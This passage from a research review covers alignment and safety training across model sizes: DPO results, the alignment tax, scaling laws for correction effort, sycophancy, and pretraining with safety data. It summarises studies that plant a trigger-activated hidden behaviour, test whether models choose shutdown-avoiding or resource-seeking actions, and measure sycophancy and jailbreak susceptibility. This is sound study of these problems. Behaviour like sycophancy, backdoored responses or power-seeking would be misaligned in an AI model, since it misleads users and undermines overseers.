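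The rejected answers must still resemble real attempts. With gibberish of the same length, the 14B student scored 60.9%, no better than with extra SFT. It scored 62.6% when real wrong programs were paired with their own problems, 62.0% when they were paired with the wrong problems, and 61.7% when the same programs had their tokens shuffled. Much of the benefit therefore didn't depend on correcting a specific mistake. This fits Xiao and colleagues' finding that neither the most extreme nor the most similar answer makes the best contrast, although they selected answers by reward and Cai and colleagues by probability.

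The advantage of using small models' mistakes is less general than the main table suggests. When each student gave only its single most likely program, training on the 0.5B model's mistakes beat training on the student's own by 1.6 points at 7B, but the two tied at 72B. On MATH-500, only one of the four smaller Qwen models tested with the 72B student produced mistakes that worked better than the student's own. Both tasks also have answers that a program can check, unlike ordinary conversation. If a developer rejects a small model's conversational replies, a large student might just learn to avoid the small model's style, which would do little to correct the student's own subtler faults.

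## Whether small models gain as much, and what they lose

In Cai and colleagues' coding experiments, DPO worked about equally well in models of 7B to 72B parameters. Results for smaller models are much less consistent. Some gained a great deal from alignment training, while others gained almost nothing or got worse at tasks the training didn't cover.

### Two early results that seem to conflict

Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred answers from their 1.3B model after alignment training to answers from the original GPT-3, a 175B base model. This held even when GPT-3 was prompted with examples of how to follow instructions. This well-known result seems to show that small models gain a great deal from such training.

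Six months earlier, Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google had reported nearly the opposite in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021). They used instruction tuning, a form of SFT on existing datasets rewritten as instructions. They trained models of several sizes on about 40 tasks and tested them on kinds of task left out of the training, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Models of 68B and 137B parameters improved substantially, but models of 422M, 2B and 8B did worse than before the training.

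Ouyang and colleagues compared the final performance of a small model that had post-training with that of a large model that hadn't. By their labellers' standards, post-training made more difference than a 135-fold increase in size. This doesn't show that the small model gained more from post-training than the large one did, and the post-trained 175B model outperformed both. Wei and colleagues instead measured gains, by comparing each model before and after post-training.

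The two studies also used different measures. Ouyang and colleagues asked which answers people preferred, on prompts much like those used in training, while Wei and colleagues measured accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of task. A small model could easily improve in preference ratings and decline in accuracy on unfamiliar tasks, and Ouyang and colleagues saw drops on public language tests after RLHF. Their 1.3B model may have been a much better assistant than GPT-3 despite having far less knowledge.

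Even at 137B parameters, instruction tuning improved results on only three of seven tests of common sense and of working out what a pronoun refers to. In those tests, the model completes an unfinished passage, which a base model can already do, so instructions add little. But when Wei and colleagues trained on the same datasets without instructions, results on unseen tasks were substantially worse. The larger models therefore seem to have learned to follow instructions in general, while the smaller ones may have learned only the 40 tasks they were trained on.

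### The tax in Anthropic's early models

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues studied the alignment tax in seven models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Anthropic had pretrained each model on the same amount of text, 400 billion tokens. In most of the experiments, the team did no alignment training. They instead began each test with a long prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant.

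On HumanEval and QuixBugs, two tests of writing short Python functions, the prompt made the smaller models significantly worse and the 13B and 52B models noticeably better. The team suggests that the prompt confused the smaller models. It was 4,600 words long, or roughly 6,000 tokens, and would have filled about three-quarters of the models' context window, so a small model had to pick out a short programming problem at the end of a long, unrelated conversation.

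On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt caused a small loss at every size, with no significant difference between small and large models. Changing the test's format affected scores far more than the prompt did. So even within one study, the alignment tax was higher for small models on coding but not on word prediction.

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, and removing it restores the original scores. The small models therefore still had the ability to program, even though the prompt lowered their coding scores. Askell and colleagues also trained the prompt's effect into the weights, a method they called context distillation. The model learned to produce the same next-token probabilities without the prompt as it had with it. Scores on Lambada again fell only slightly.

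RLHF produced a similar split between small and large models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that average accuracy on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and language rose in the 13B and 52B models but fell in the smaller ones, a loss it calls "severe". Coding performance followed the same pattern, although the RLHF training data contained hardly any code.

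| Intervention | Test | Smaller models | 13B and 52B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant prompt | Python functions | Worse | Better |
| Assistant prompt | Lambada | Slightly worse | Slightly worse |
| RLHF | Seven language tests, without worked examples | Worse | Better |
| RLHF | Python functions | Worse | Better |

RLHF improved the large models' scores only when the test questions came without worked examples. With a few examples in the prompt, the 13B and 52B models scored about the same before and after RLHF, so the training probably had not made them more knowledgeable. It seems to have taught them much the same thing as worked examples do, which is what kind of answer the test requires. In coding, the model without RLHF did slightly better with a suitable prompt than the model with RLHF.

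Some of the apparent turning point between small and large models could also come from how well they handled the test format. The researchers listed the possible answers in each multiple-choice question, which tended to raise large models' scores and lower small models' scores.

On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the improvement from RLHF increased with model size. Honesty was one of the training's aims, so larger models here gained more alignment and also lost less from the training. The researchers warn that studying alignment only in small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

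### Predictable stories

Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, found that post-training causes a loss in creative writing, where accuracy is not the aim, and that this loss is smaller in larger models. The study gave models the beginning of a published story and had them write the next sentence. It then measured how surprising each token was under the model, both in the model's sentence and in the author's real one. For base models, the author's sentence was a little over twice as surprising as the model's own. Post-training usually raised this ratio by making the models' sentences more predictable.

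The table gives the ratios for stories from *The New Yorker*.

| Family | Size | Base model | Post-trained model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 7B | 2.18 | 3.01 | 38% |
| OLMo 2 | 13B | 2.19 | 2.48 | 13% |
| OLMo 2 | 32B | 2.15 | 2.32 | 8% |
| OLMo 3 | 7B | 2.20 | 3.30 | 50% |
| OLMo 3 | 32B | 2.15 | 2.99 | 39% |
| Gemma 3 | 4B | 2.21 | 3.90 | 76% |
| Gemma 3 | 12B | 2.15 | 3.29 | 53% |
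| Gemma 3 | 27B | 2.33 | 3.60 | 55% |

The base models' ratios hardly depend on size, so the trend comes from post-training. In all three families, the increase is smaller in the largest model than in the smallest, and a second set of stories gave the same result. But the trend is steady only in OLMo 2, and in Gemma 3 it stops at 12B.

Model family also matters at least as much as size. The 32B OLMo 3 model had about the same tax as the 7B OLMo 2 model, while post-training slightly lowered the ratio in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B. An 8B model can evidently avoid this loss in post-training. Sui concludes that the tax results from training choices and is not inevitable.

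These ratios have a weakness, because a model naturally gives its own writing low surprise scores. When a separate model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored the sentences of four post-trained models, the authors' sentences were only 1.02 to 1.16 times as surprising as the models'. Two of the four were the 4B and 12B Gemma models. On the *New Yorker* stories, both Gemma models' sentences had a median surprise of 2.74 nats per token, so the 12B model's advantage in the table disappeared. Sui did not rescore any base models this way, so it is unclear whether the tax would still shrink with size under an independent scorer.

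Predictable writing is also not always worse. Sui used a model trained on experts' judgements to rate the quality of the sentences. More surprising sentences tended to score higher, but the correlations averaged only about 0.1.

### A loss that grows with size

Larger models lose more on one measure. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested how well models predict what people do in games played over several rounds. In some games, people bargained over money or the price of an item. In others, they decided whether to trust a seller, or played games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or betray the other.

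The team compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 decisions people had made in games. For each decision, they gave the model the game so far and recorded the probability it assigned to each choice. They calculated the correlation between these probabilities and people's choices. They excluded pairs in which neither model predicted well or one rarely gave a valid choice. In the remaining 235 comparisons, the base model did better in 213.

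| Game | Base model's lead in correlation, under 3B | Base model's lead, 14B and above |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Negotiation | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Repeated two-choice games | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Prompt format doesn't explain the base models' lead. They still won about five times as often as the post-trained versions, whether both received plain text or the chat format that only the post-trained versions had learned. Explicitly asking the models to predict what a human would do didn't help the post-trained versions catch up either.

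Shapira and colleagues argue that alignment training teaches models the behavior people approve of, while many players bluff or retaliate. Their other tests fit this account. Post-trained models won 57 of 71 comparisons on games played only once, and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries, where there is no opponent. They also won most comparisons in the first round of the longer games, before either player had anything to retaliate for. If training had simply damaged the models, they should have done worse on these tests too.

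In the games played once, the post-trained models' predictions were also closer to the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Their average correlation with it was 0.41, compared with 0.28 for the base models. People's choices had a correlation of 0.62 with it, so predictions close to the equilibrium would often have been right.

The lead could grow with model size even if alignment training distorted large models no more than small ones. If training halved every model's correlation, a base model that started at 0.4 would lose 0.2 and one that started at 0.7 would lose 0.35. Larger base models may have more understanding of human behaviour to lose. The size groups also mix model families, so differences in training recipe could explain part of the trend.

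Still, the results show why a single figure for the alignment tax can be misleading. The early benchmarks tested whether models could understand a question and answer it correctly, which alignment training encourages. To predict a player's revenge, a model must give high probability to behaviour that the training discourages. Larger models could therefore lose less than smaller ones on the first kind of test and more on the second.

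### Learning from an aligned teacher

In *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models*, Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a larger aligned model could help small ones gain more. After fine-tuning all their models on 10,000 instruction examples, they compared ordinary DPO with their own method, ADPA+, on about 7,000 preference pairs. GPT-4 rated the models' answers out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

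| Model | Score before | Gain from DPO | Gain from ADPA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danube3 500M | 2.54 | −0.02 | +0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.29 | +0.11 | +0.73 |
| Danube2 1.8B | 3.80 | +0.07 | +0.60 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4.26 | +0.03 | +0.82 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.30 | +0.34 | – |

Mistral 7B gained 0.34 from DPO, while the two Danube models gained almost nothing. But Llama 2 7B gained less than the 1B and 1.8B models, so size does not fully explain the difference. On a second preference dataset, Llama 2 gained 0.25, compared with about 0.1 for the 1B and 1.8B models and −0.02 for the 500M model. Larger models may tend to gain more, but the trend is weak enough that changing the dataset can hide it.

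ADPA+ uses two versions of the teacher, one from before DPO and one from after it. In the first stage, the student learns to match the trained teacher's probabilities for each token, on both the preferred and the rejected answers. In the second, the student writes its own answers, and at every position the method compares the two teachers' probabilities for each possible next token:

advantage = β × log(probability after DPO / probability before DPO)

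A positive advantage means that DPO made the teacher more likely to choose that token. The student shifts its probabilities towards tokens with a high advantage, and continues to train on the preferred answers so that it doesn't drift too far. Ordinary DPO only indicates which of two whole answers is better, whereas the teachers score many possible tokens at every position, so the student gets far more information from the same dataset.

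When Gao and colleagues removed the comparison with the earlier teacher from the second stage and trained the 500M student only to imitate the trained teacher, the student won just 32% of matchups against the full version of that stage. A student apparently gains more from learning how alignment training changed the teacher's answers than from copying the trained teacher's answers.

With an aligned teacher, the 1B model gained more than six times as much as it had from DPO, so it could learn more about these preferences than its small DPO gain suggested. Llama 2 7B gained even more, so the benefit isn't specific to small models. The gains aren't fully comparable because the students had different teachers, with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

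In the study's more recent test, Llama 3.2 1B showed no overall alignment tax like the one Anthropic saw in 2022. Its average on six benchmarks rose from 42.0 to 42.7 after DPO. One of the six, TruthfulQA, measures truthfulness, which alignment training is meant to improve. Without it, the average was 42.2 both before and after DPO, and 42.5 after ADPA+. Some individual scores rose and others fell. Accuracy on school maths problems, for example, fell from 6.8% to 5.2% with ADPA+.

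### Why small models sometimes fall behind

Researchers most often propose limited capacity as the explanation. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning roughly 40 tasks might use up all of a small model's capacity, leaving none for the general skill of following instructions, but they did not test this. Similarly, the Anthropic team cites research showing that larger networks are less prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites older abilities.

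More direct evidence comes from Anthropic's reward models, which had to judge both helpfulness and harmlessness. The two often conflict, because refusing a request is safe but unhelpful. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, giving ten times as much weight to the harmlessness data lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a 13-million-parameter model but by only 1.5% in a 52B one. The larger model was better able to learn one goal without getting worse at the other. However, 13 million parameters was tiny even by 2022 standards, and results from reward models may not carry over to policies, the models that generate responses.

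The results with an aligned teacher suggest that capacity becomes a serious limit somewhere below 1B. The 500M model gained about a third as much as the 1B and 1.8B models. There was no clear trend between 1B and 7B, and models of those sizes gained far less from ordinary DPO than they could have.

The effects of weak pretraining are hard to separate from those of limited capacity, because a small model learns less from the same text. Askell and colleagues trained all their models on equal amounts of text, so a shortage of data in the smaller models can't explain their results. But small models are now trained on much more text. Gemma 3 1B was trained on five times as many tokens as Anthropic's 52B model. If the early alignment taxes came partly from weak pretraining, they should be lower today at the same parameter count. The lack of an overall tax in Llama 3.2 1B is consistent with this,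 but it is weak evidence because it comes from one model trained with a different method.

The training data may also suit large models better. Anthropic collected its human feedback mainly on conversations with 52B models, and acknowledges that this could have favoured large models because the answers resembled what those models would write. A small model would have been learning, in part, to judge and avoid mistakes it never makes.

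Gao and colleagues ran experiments that support this explanation. They varied the text on which the teachers gave a 1.8B student token-by-token feedback, and compared each variant with the standard method, which uses the student's own answers.

| Text on which the teachers advised | Win rate against the standard method |
|---|---|
| Answers written by the teacher | 30.5% |
| Preferred answers from the dataset | 30.6% |
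| Rejected answers from the dataset | 49.1% |

Advice on excellent answers was much less useful than advice on the student's own answers. A small model rarely gets halfway through an excellent answer by itself, so guidance on how to continue one does little to help it. The rejected answers may have worked well because they were closer to the student's usual writing. The team ran this comparison only at 1.8B parameters, so a large student might show the same pattern.

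Small models also seem to have trouble learning from demonstrations that are too sophisticated. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* that models of up to 3B parameters did not consistently benefit from imitating long written-out reasoning or the solutions of much larger teachers. They often learned more from shorter, simpler solutions, and a mixture of the two kinds worked better than either alone. The study tested reasoning skill, not alignment in the usual sense, but training on elaborate assistant answers could cause a similar problem.

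Untuned training settings could produce the same results as limited capacity. Wei and colleagues trained every model for 30,000 steps at the same learning rate and tested only the final checkpoint. A small model might have followed instructions better after 3,000 steps, before it specialised in the training tasks. The Anthropic team could not get RLHF to run stably on its 3B code model and left it out of the coding results, which suggests that the smaller models weren't trained under ideal conditions.

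Viano and colleagues found that the best settings can differ greatly between small and large models, which makes this explanation more plausible. Poor settings may also partly explain why Li found that algorithms ranked differently at 0.5B and 7B. Apart from the 500M model, which gained little even with a teacher, there is hardly any evidence of losses in small models that better data or settings could not have prevented.

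## Whether safety training takes more effort in larger models

A model that keeps its abilities through safety training may still need a lot of data or compute to reach a target level of safety. Most evidence on size and safety comes from the behaviour of models whose developers have already finished training them, which is easier to measure than the effort the training took.

### Comparisons of finished models

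*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested how 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters, responded to harmful requests. Many of the requests were worded to get around safety training, and a separate model judged whether each response was unsafe. The team found no general link between size and safety. Larger Gemma models were safer than smaller ones, but larger GPT-OSS, Qwen, Llama and distilled DeepSeek models were less safe. The Gemma and GPT-OSS trends are based on only two models each.

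Even within one family, whether the larger model is safer can depend on whether the models reason before answering. On one set of requests, Qwen3 32B responded unsafely 7.0% of the time when it answered directly, compared with 8.8% for Qwen3 8B. When the models reasoned in writing first, the rates were 21.9% for the 32B model and 15.6% for the 8B model. Those two rates include cases where the reasoning contained unsafe text but the model then refused. The larger model also did worse on final answers alone, at 13.3% compared with 11.5%.

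Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) surveyed 121 models in *aiXamine* and found that scores in the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families rose with model size up to about 4B parameters, then flattened. The 0.8B Qwen3.5 model scored 59.0, the 4B model 73.4, and the 27B model only three points more than the 4B. The researchers suggest that models below about 4B may lack the capacity to generalise safety principles.

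However, this score averages nine groups of tests, including factual accuracy, secure coding, privacy and fairness, so the rise up to 4B could mostly reflect better general ability. Between 4B and 27B, Qwen3.5's score for handling harmful content rose only from 85.2 to 85.6. Its fairness score rose by 12 points, which accounts for almost half of the overall gain.

Neither survey can isolate the effect of size. Li and colleagues acknowledge that developers' safety data, methods and effort are "not directly comparable", and they found large differences in safety between Qwen models that share a base model but were post-trained differently. Deniz and colleagues treat the models within a family as differing only in size, but the larger Gemma 3 models were also pretrained on more data.

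A more basic problem is that a finished model's safety doesn't show how much safety training went into it. Suppose an 8B and a 70B model from the same developer refuse harmful requests equally often. They may have needed the same amount of safety training, or the developer may have given the 70B model ten times as much because more people would use it.

### A separate power law for each risk

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes measuring the effort directly and fitting it with a power law:

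B(N) = a × N^α

N is the model's size, usually its parameter count. B is the effort a given training method needs to bring the model from a stated starting point to a fixed target, such as giving false answers to no more than 10% of questions. The constant a and the exponent α can differ between risks, since false answers and flattery need not become harder to correct at the same rate. They can also change when someone invents a better method.

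The target should limit how much ability a model loses and how often it refuses harmless requests, because otherwise a model could pass by refusing everything. Among the models Deniz and colleagues tested, those that better resisted attempts to bypass their safety training also tended to refuse more harmless requests (r = −0.39).

Canale suggests measuring effort by the number of distinct failures that a fixed search finds, the data or compute needed for training, or the ability lost in reaching the target. The exponents published so far are for compute. The compute needed per example is proportional to N, so α would be 1 if models of every size needed the same number of examples. The exponent for the number of examples is therefore α − 1, which means that larger models need fewer examples if α is below 1 and more if it is above 1.

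With α = 0.48, the value Canale measured for one risk, a model 100 times larger needs about 9 times the compute (100^0.48) and about a tenth of the examples (100^−0.52). Whether this counts as more effort depends on whether examples or compute are scarcer. The larger model would be cheaper to correct for a team that pays experts to write every example, but more expensive for a team that already has the examples and pays only for computing time.

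Canale calls scaling helpful when α is below 1, assuming that the budget for safety training grows in proportion to N. At α = 0.48, a model 100 times larger would need 9 times the compute for safety training out of a budget 100 times larger, so safety training would take up about a tenth of its former share. The threshold depends on how the budget grows with N. In the Gemma 3 family, where larger models also trained on more tokens, pretraining compute rises as about N^1.6, so safety training would keep a constant share of it at α = 1.6. For a team with a fixed budget, the threshold is zero, because any increase in the compute needed is a problem.

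### Correcting models from 0.5B to 72B

Canale preregistered the plan and analysis, then measured three of these exponents in Qwen2.5 base models of seven sizes. Each test item was a question with two possible answers, scored from the probabilities the model assigned to each.

For truthfulness, the model chose between a true and a false answer to questions such as whether Nigeria has won a Nobel Prize, with a target of at most 10% false answers. For stated dispositions, the model answered questions about power, wealth, survival and accepting correction, including one about whether to accept a chance to run a small country. The target was at most 5% risky answers. For sycophancy, an invented user described their views before asking a question, and the target was for the model's answer to match those views at most 55% of the time.

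Canale used the same LoRA training for all sizes, with the same learning rate and batches of 32 examples. Canale then counted how many examples a model needed to meet the target and still meet it at the next check, without losing more than two points on a test of general knowledge. Canale planned three runs at each size except 72B, which had one.

| What the training corrected | Exponent for compute | Interval | Compute for a model 100 times larger | Examples for a model 100 times larger |
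|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | 0.8 times as much | about 1/130 as many |
| Risky dispositions | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | 9 times as much | about 1/11 as many |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | 60 times as much | about 3/5 as many |

By Canale's rule, correcting false answers and risky dispositions took less compute relative to model size as models grew. The result for sycophancy is undetermined because its interval includes 1. Across that interval, a model 100 times larger would need between 11 and about 350 times the compute.

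These exponents also imply that doubling model size roughly halves the number of examples needed to correct false answers and cuts the number needed for risky dispositions by about 30%. The reduction for false answers is close to what Raghavendra and colleagues' curves imply for instruction following.

In a fourth experiment, models of every size needed about the same number of safety examples. Canale trained five Qwen2.5 chat models of 0.5B to 14B parameters to show a hidden behaviour only when a prompt contained a certain trigger. When the safety examples included the trigger, 128 to 256 of them removed the behaviour at every size. The exponent for compute was 1.01, close to the value of 1 expected if the number of examples does not change with model size, but the interval was very wide (−0.15 to 2.17).

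When the safety examples did not include the trigger, training on 4,096 of them failed to remove the behaviour at four of the five model sizes, so Canale could not estimate an exponent. Including the trigger mattered far more than model size. The failure may be partly due to the experiment's design, since the planted behaviour was in a set of added weights that the safety training could counteract but not change.

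### How far to trust the low exponents

Larger models may look easier to correct partly because they start closer to the target. Before training, the rate of false answers was 53% in the smallest model and 12% in the largest, which was only two percentage points above the target. Canale repeated the analysis with a relative target of half each model's starting rate. The exponent for truthfulness was then 0.57, with an interval of 0.10 to 1.00, compared with 0.09 when calculated in the same way for the original target. Much of the larger models' apparent advantage therefore came from their better starting point.

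The original result still holds. A developer who needs a model with at most 10% false answers will have less training to do with a 72B model. But the result is weaker evidence that a large model learns more from each safety example. Dispositions are a better test of that, because models of every size started with similar rates of risky answers, between 37% and 48%. With a relative target, the exponent for dispositions stayed low, at 0.44.

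The result may also depend too much on the smallest model. The 0.5B model lost general knowledge during correction, and met the target within the permitted loss in only one of its six runs on truthfulness and dispositions. High effort at the small end lowers the slope of the whole fitted line. Without the models below 3B, the exponents rose to 0.18 for truthfulness and 0.71 for dispositions. When the fits allowed the slope to change with size, it was about 1.15 for truthfulness and 0.99 for dispositions at 72B, though with wide intervals. A larger model at the top of the range may therefore need about as many examples as a slightly smaller one.

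Canale gives a mathematical reason to expect such a rise. If the total effort is a sum of power laws with different exponents, the fastest-growing part makes up more of the total as models grow, so the overall slope increases. Suppose correcting one kind of error takes 10 × N^0.3 units of effort and correcting another takes 0.1 × N^1.3, with N in billions of parameters. At 1B, the second kind accounts for 1% of the effort and the overall slope is 0.31. At 10B, the slope is only 0.39. At 100B, the two kinds take equal effort and the slope is 0.8, and at 10,000B it is 1.29. Extrapolating from experiments on models up to 10B would badly underestimate the effort needed for much larger ones. However, the argument depends on the effort being such a sum, and an ability that appears only above a certain size could lower the slope instead.

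Canale then repeated the truthfulness and disposition experiments on five Qwen3 base models from 0.6B to 14B. The exponents were again below 1, at −0.53 for truthfulness and 0.30 for dispositions. The smallest model never met either target. Without it, the exponent for dispositions rose to 0.85, with an interval of 0.52 to 1.20, while truthfulness still took relatively less effort in larger models. This time, the truthfulness result also held with a relative target. Each finding therefore held up in one model family but weakened under at least one check in the other.

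The experiments are also very different from the safety training of a real assistant. They use two-choice questions, so some of what a model learns may be how to handle the format, and LoRA is only one training method. The Qwen2.5 models differ in architecture and pretraining settings as well as size. The measured effort excludes searching for failures and testing the corrected model, although testing took 45% to 71% of the computing time for models of 3B parameters or more.

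A developer cannot estimate the total effort of safety training by adding up the effort each correction takes, because training on one problem can also reduce another. Training on truthfulness lowered the rate of risky dispositions by 16 points on average, and training on dispositions lowered the rate of false answers by 14 points. Training against sycophancy hardly changed either rate.

### Resistance to misleading inputs

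Canale found a similar exponent for a different kind of safety by reanalysing public data from Howe and colleagues. Howe's team had trained Pythia models of eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, to classify text correctly even when it had been altered to cause errors. On the main task, identifying spam, the compute needed to reduce the success rate of these alterations to 10% grew as N^0.60, with an interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent.

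A threshold of 1 suits this family because all its models trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so their pretraining compute is proportional to size. Reaching the target took about 0.3% of pretraining compute in the smallest model and 0.03% in the largest. The exponents on three other tasks were between 0.35 and 0.49.

The training recipe changed with model size, though. The smallest models trained for up to 60 rounds and the largest for only five, and the altered texts became harder more slowly for the small models. This probably overstated the effort needed to protect small models, which would lower the exponent. Among the four sizes trained for the same number of rounds, the estimated exponent was 0.25, but with so few models the interval was wide, from −0.37 to 0.87.

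The choice of training examples had a larger effect than any difference between sizes. When the models trained on a weaker kind of alteration, none reached the target against the stronger kind with any amount of effort Canale could measure. These models were small classifiers, which only sort text into categories, so the results are at best indirect evidence about assistants.

### Sycophancy as a test case

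A common failure is not necessarily hard to correct, and sycophancy is an example. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred. Canale cites a 2023 study by Jerry Wei and colleagues, which found the same trend in Google's PaLM models up to 540B parameters, but also that a small amount of synthetic data was enough to reduce the problem.

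Canale's own results have the same pattern. Before training, the Qwen2.5 models' answers matched the user's views 61% of the time at 0.5B and 96% at 72B, with most of the rise coming from political questions. But the number of examples needed to correct this was roughly flat up to 7B and lower at 14B and 32B.

The single planned run at 72B seemed to break the pattern because it needed between 2,048 and 4,096 examples. Canale added two more runs that differed only in their random seed, and both met the target after 128 to 256 examples, like the 14B and 32B models. Including all three runs changed the exponent from 0.89 to 0.83, but it was still undetermined. From the planned run alone, readers could easily have concluded that sycophancy suddenly becomes much harder to correct in very large models.

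The training method may explain why a model that almost always agrees with the user needs so few examples. Canale trained each model to give the same answer when the prompt included the user's self-description as it had given without the description. The model could already produce that answer and only had to learn to ignore the description. The superficial alignment hypothesis describes this kind of case. Teaching a model to correct users tactfully in a long conversation could take many more examples.

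The 2,000 test items came from only 55 questions, and allowing for this widened the interval for the exponent to 0.30–1.49. A matching rate near 50% doesn't prove that a model ignores the user's views, since it could follow them on some questions and oppose them on others.

The first premise, that sycophancy grows with size, is not settled either. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested models on questions with correct answers and found that larger models gave in to a user's wrong opinion less often. But when larger models did abandon a correct answer, they tended to become more confident. In *SyPS* (2026), which measures how much social cues in a prompt change a model's answers, the largest model, with 70B parameters, was the least sensitive to those cues. Models between 7B and 14B differed so much that size alone was a poor predictor of their sensitivity.

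In vision-language models, which take images as well as text, sycophancy has both fallen and risen with size. In *SycoPhantasy* (2026), small models scored fantasy characters, and the sycophancy rate fell steeply with size (r = −0.96). The published significance level implies that the comparison included only six models. Canale cites a 2026 study by Hong and Quan in which visual sycophancy rose from 72% to 95% between the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5-VL.

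Some of this disagreement probably comes from the kinds of questions asked. A larger model is more likely to have the correct answer to a factual question, which it can keep to when a user disagrees. A political question has no agreed answer, and a larger model may be better at predicting what a person with the stated views would want to hear. This would explain Perez and colleagues' result and the one in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, but not the opposite trends in vision-language models.

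Post-training can also change the trend. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety testing, cites work showing that preference training can make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on the bias in the comparisons. It lists preference data, model family and test design as possible causes of apparent size effects. Canale corrected base models, so the exponent doesn't measure the effort needed to undo sycophancy learned from human preferences.

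### Safety data in pretraining

The exponents all measure effort from a given base model, but developers can also change the base model. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, divided pretraining text into short passages and added a label after each one, marking it as safe or naming the kind of harm it contained. They did the same to the answers used for SFT. The trained model then labels its own text as it writes, and stops if it labels a passage unsafe.

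The main experiment used a 1.7B model trained on 100 billion tokens, which means hundreds of millions of verdicts. The table shows how often four versions of this model complied with harmful requests during an attempt to bypass their safety training. All four had the usual safety examples in SFT.

| Verdicts in pretraining | Verdicts in SFT | Unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 64% |
| Yes | No | 65% |
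| No | Yes | 18% |
| Yes | Yes | 7% |

Verdicts in pretraining alone had no effect, probably because ordinary SFT data did not train the model to keep using them. With verdicts in both pretraining and SFT, the model was less than half as likely to comply as with verdicts in SFT alone. It also recognised 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80%, though it wrongly flagged slightly more safe ones.

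The team repeated the comparison at 135M, 360M and 4B parameters. At every size, models trained with verdicts in both stages recognised unsafe text better than models trained with verdicts only in SFT, but the SFT-only models improved rapidly as they grew and partly caught up. Li and colleagues suggest that larger models can learn more from the limited range of situations in post-training data. This is consistent with most of Canale's estimates, which imply that larger models need fewer safety examples.

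The sweep measured how well each model did after training, though, not how much training it needed to reach a fixed standard. Some of the catching up may also be a ceiling effect, since the models with verdicts in both stages had less room to improve. A gap remained at 4B, and the experiment can't show whether it would close in a much larger model.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed the descriptions of AI in pretraining data. They trained 6.9B-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. For one model, about 1% of the data was added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of which served goals such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources.

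The ordinary base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with the added documents. The documents described situations similar to those in the test, but the improvement was about as large on a second set of questions with no matching documents, where the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Removing most text about AI from the pretraining data helped less, lowering the rates to 31% and 22% on the two sets.

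Both models then went through the same SFT and DPO, which included about 150,000 safety conversations and 26,000 safety preference pairs. Even with a system prompt instructing them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the other model. This standard safety training did not make up for the difference in pretraining.

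The comparison is somewhat unfair to post-training, as Tice and colleagues acknowledge, because the safety examples mostly concerned users asking for dangerous or toxic material, while the test concerned AI systems seeking power or deceiving people. Training on data like Kutasov and colleagues' advice on ethical dilemmas might have had a larger effect. The test's two-choice format is another limitation, since OpenAI's midtraining experiment improved multiple-choice answers but had little consistent benefit in more realistic tests.

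Tice and colleagues trained another model with added documents about AI systems behaving badly. Before post-training, it chose the misaligned action 51% of the time, more often than the ordinary model, but afterwards it did so less often than the ordinary model. The researchers suggest that early exposure to more bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier for post-training to target. If so, a base model's failure rate doesn't reliably predict how much effort the model will take to correct.

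Adding safety data to pretraining can take a lot of compute. Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips to train, while all of Canale's planned Qwen2.5 runs together took 68 GPU hours. But a developer who is already training a base model only has to add the extra documents, and adding them in just the last 10% of training gave most of the benefit. Average scores on seven tests of ability fell by at most four points.

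All the models in this experiment had 6.9 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the documents would reduce the safety training needed by more or less in a larger model. Researchers could test this by applying Canale's method to base models of several sizes, trained with and without the documents, and counting the examples each one needs to reach the same target.

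## How well alignment survives further training

Some researchers test how well alignment survives further training by deliberately training against it. Others train on unrelated material, or on one narrow kind of bad behaviour to see whether it spreads. The apparent effect of model size differs between these kinds of study.

### The elasticity argument

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that alignment is fragile because alignment training uses so little data. They call a model's tendency to return to its pretraining behaviour "elasticity", and they derive it by treating the model as a compressor.

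A good compressor gives short codes to likely text and long codes to unlikely text. The ideal code for a token with probability p is −log₂ p bits long, so the average code length equals a language model's loss. Training a model therefore amounts to building a compressor for all of its training data.

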